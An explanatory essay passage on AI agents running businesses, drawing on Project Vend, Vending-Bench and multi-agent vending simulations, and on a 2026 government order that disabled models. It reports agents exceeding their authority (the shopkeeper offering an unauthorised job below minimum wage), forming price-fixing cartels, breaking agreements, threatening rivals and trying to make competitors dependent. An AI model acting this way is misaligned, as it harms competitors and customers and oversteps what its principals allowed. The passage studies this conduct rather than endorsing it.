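Experiments with AI agents in business can test the first part of the analogy, which is whether an agent can make money and how it treats competitors. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and the testing company Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first version lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models, better tools and a rule to check prices before quoting them largely ended the loss-making weeks.

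Anthropic's employees could still fool the AI shopkeeper. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead, which US law has banned since 1958. After a report of shoplifting, it offered an employee a job as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire, and the $10 an hour it proposed was below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also gave it an AI manager to impose discipline. The manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots.

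These models were from 2025, and later agents have had more responsibility. Fortune (2026) reported that an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers for a real shop in San Francisco, although Andon Labs is their legal employer. The shop was not yet successful in April 2026. Good Morning America reported that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth, while the rent was about $7,500 a month.

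Agents have done better in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending-machine business. The second version lasts a simulated year, and the agent has to manage stock, set prices and deal with suppliers who may try to cheat it. The main score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In another version, several agents compete with each other.

Some agents in these simulations tried to control their competitors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) describes Claude Fable 5's plan to turn a rival into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In Andon Labs' other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

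Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in a vending simulation that summer and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). It broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. TechFeed reports that, without being told to, Claude Opus 5 went into wholesaling and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It also put threats in business emails, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*.

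Goldie began in a similar way, buying out or underselling his competitors before he had a charter. He later controlled the landing places they needed. But the simulation has no police to hire or officials to lobby, so it cannot show whether an agent would go on to seek force or legal authority.

A model could also win without being ruthless. In an earlier contest, GPT-5.5 earned more than Claude Opus 4.7 while paying refunds and quoting prices honestly, although it did join price cartels. The models' instructions were to do whatever it took to make money, which may have encouraged the worst behaviour. Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 found less deception than in its other recent models. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, counters that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business, so their conduct in a simulation may carry over to real businesses.

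### Switching off a model

Governments can act against an AI developer much faster than Britain acted against Goldie, who governed for another eighteen months after the settlement with France. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all its customers because the US Commerce Department had barred it from giving foreigners access (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known one of its kind under American export controls, and says officials were worried about a way around the safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with extra safeguards. The order worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models and obeyed, but it would have done little to stop an agent running on computers that neither the developer nor the government controlled.
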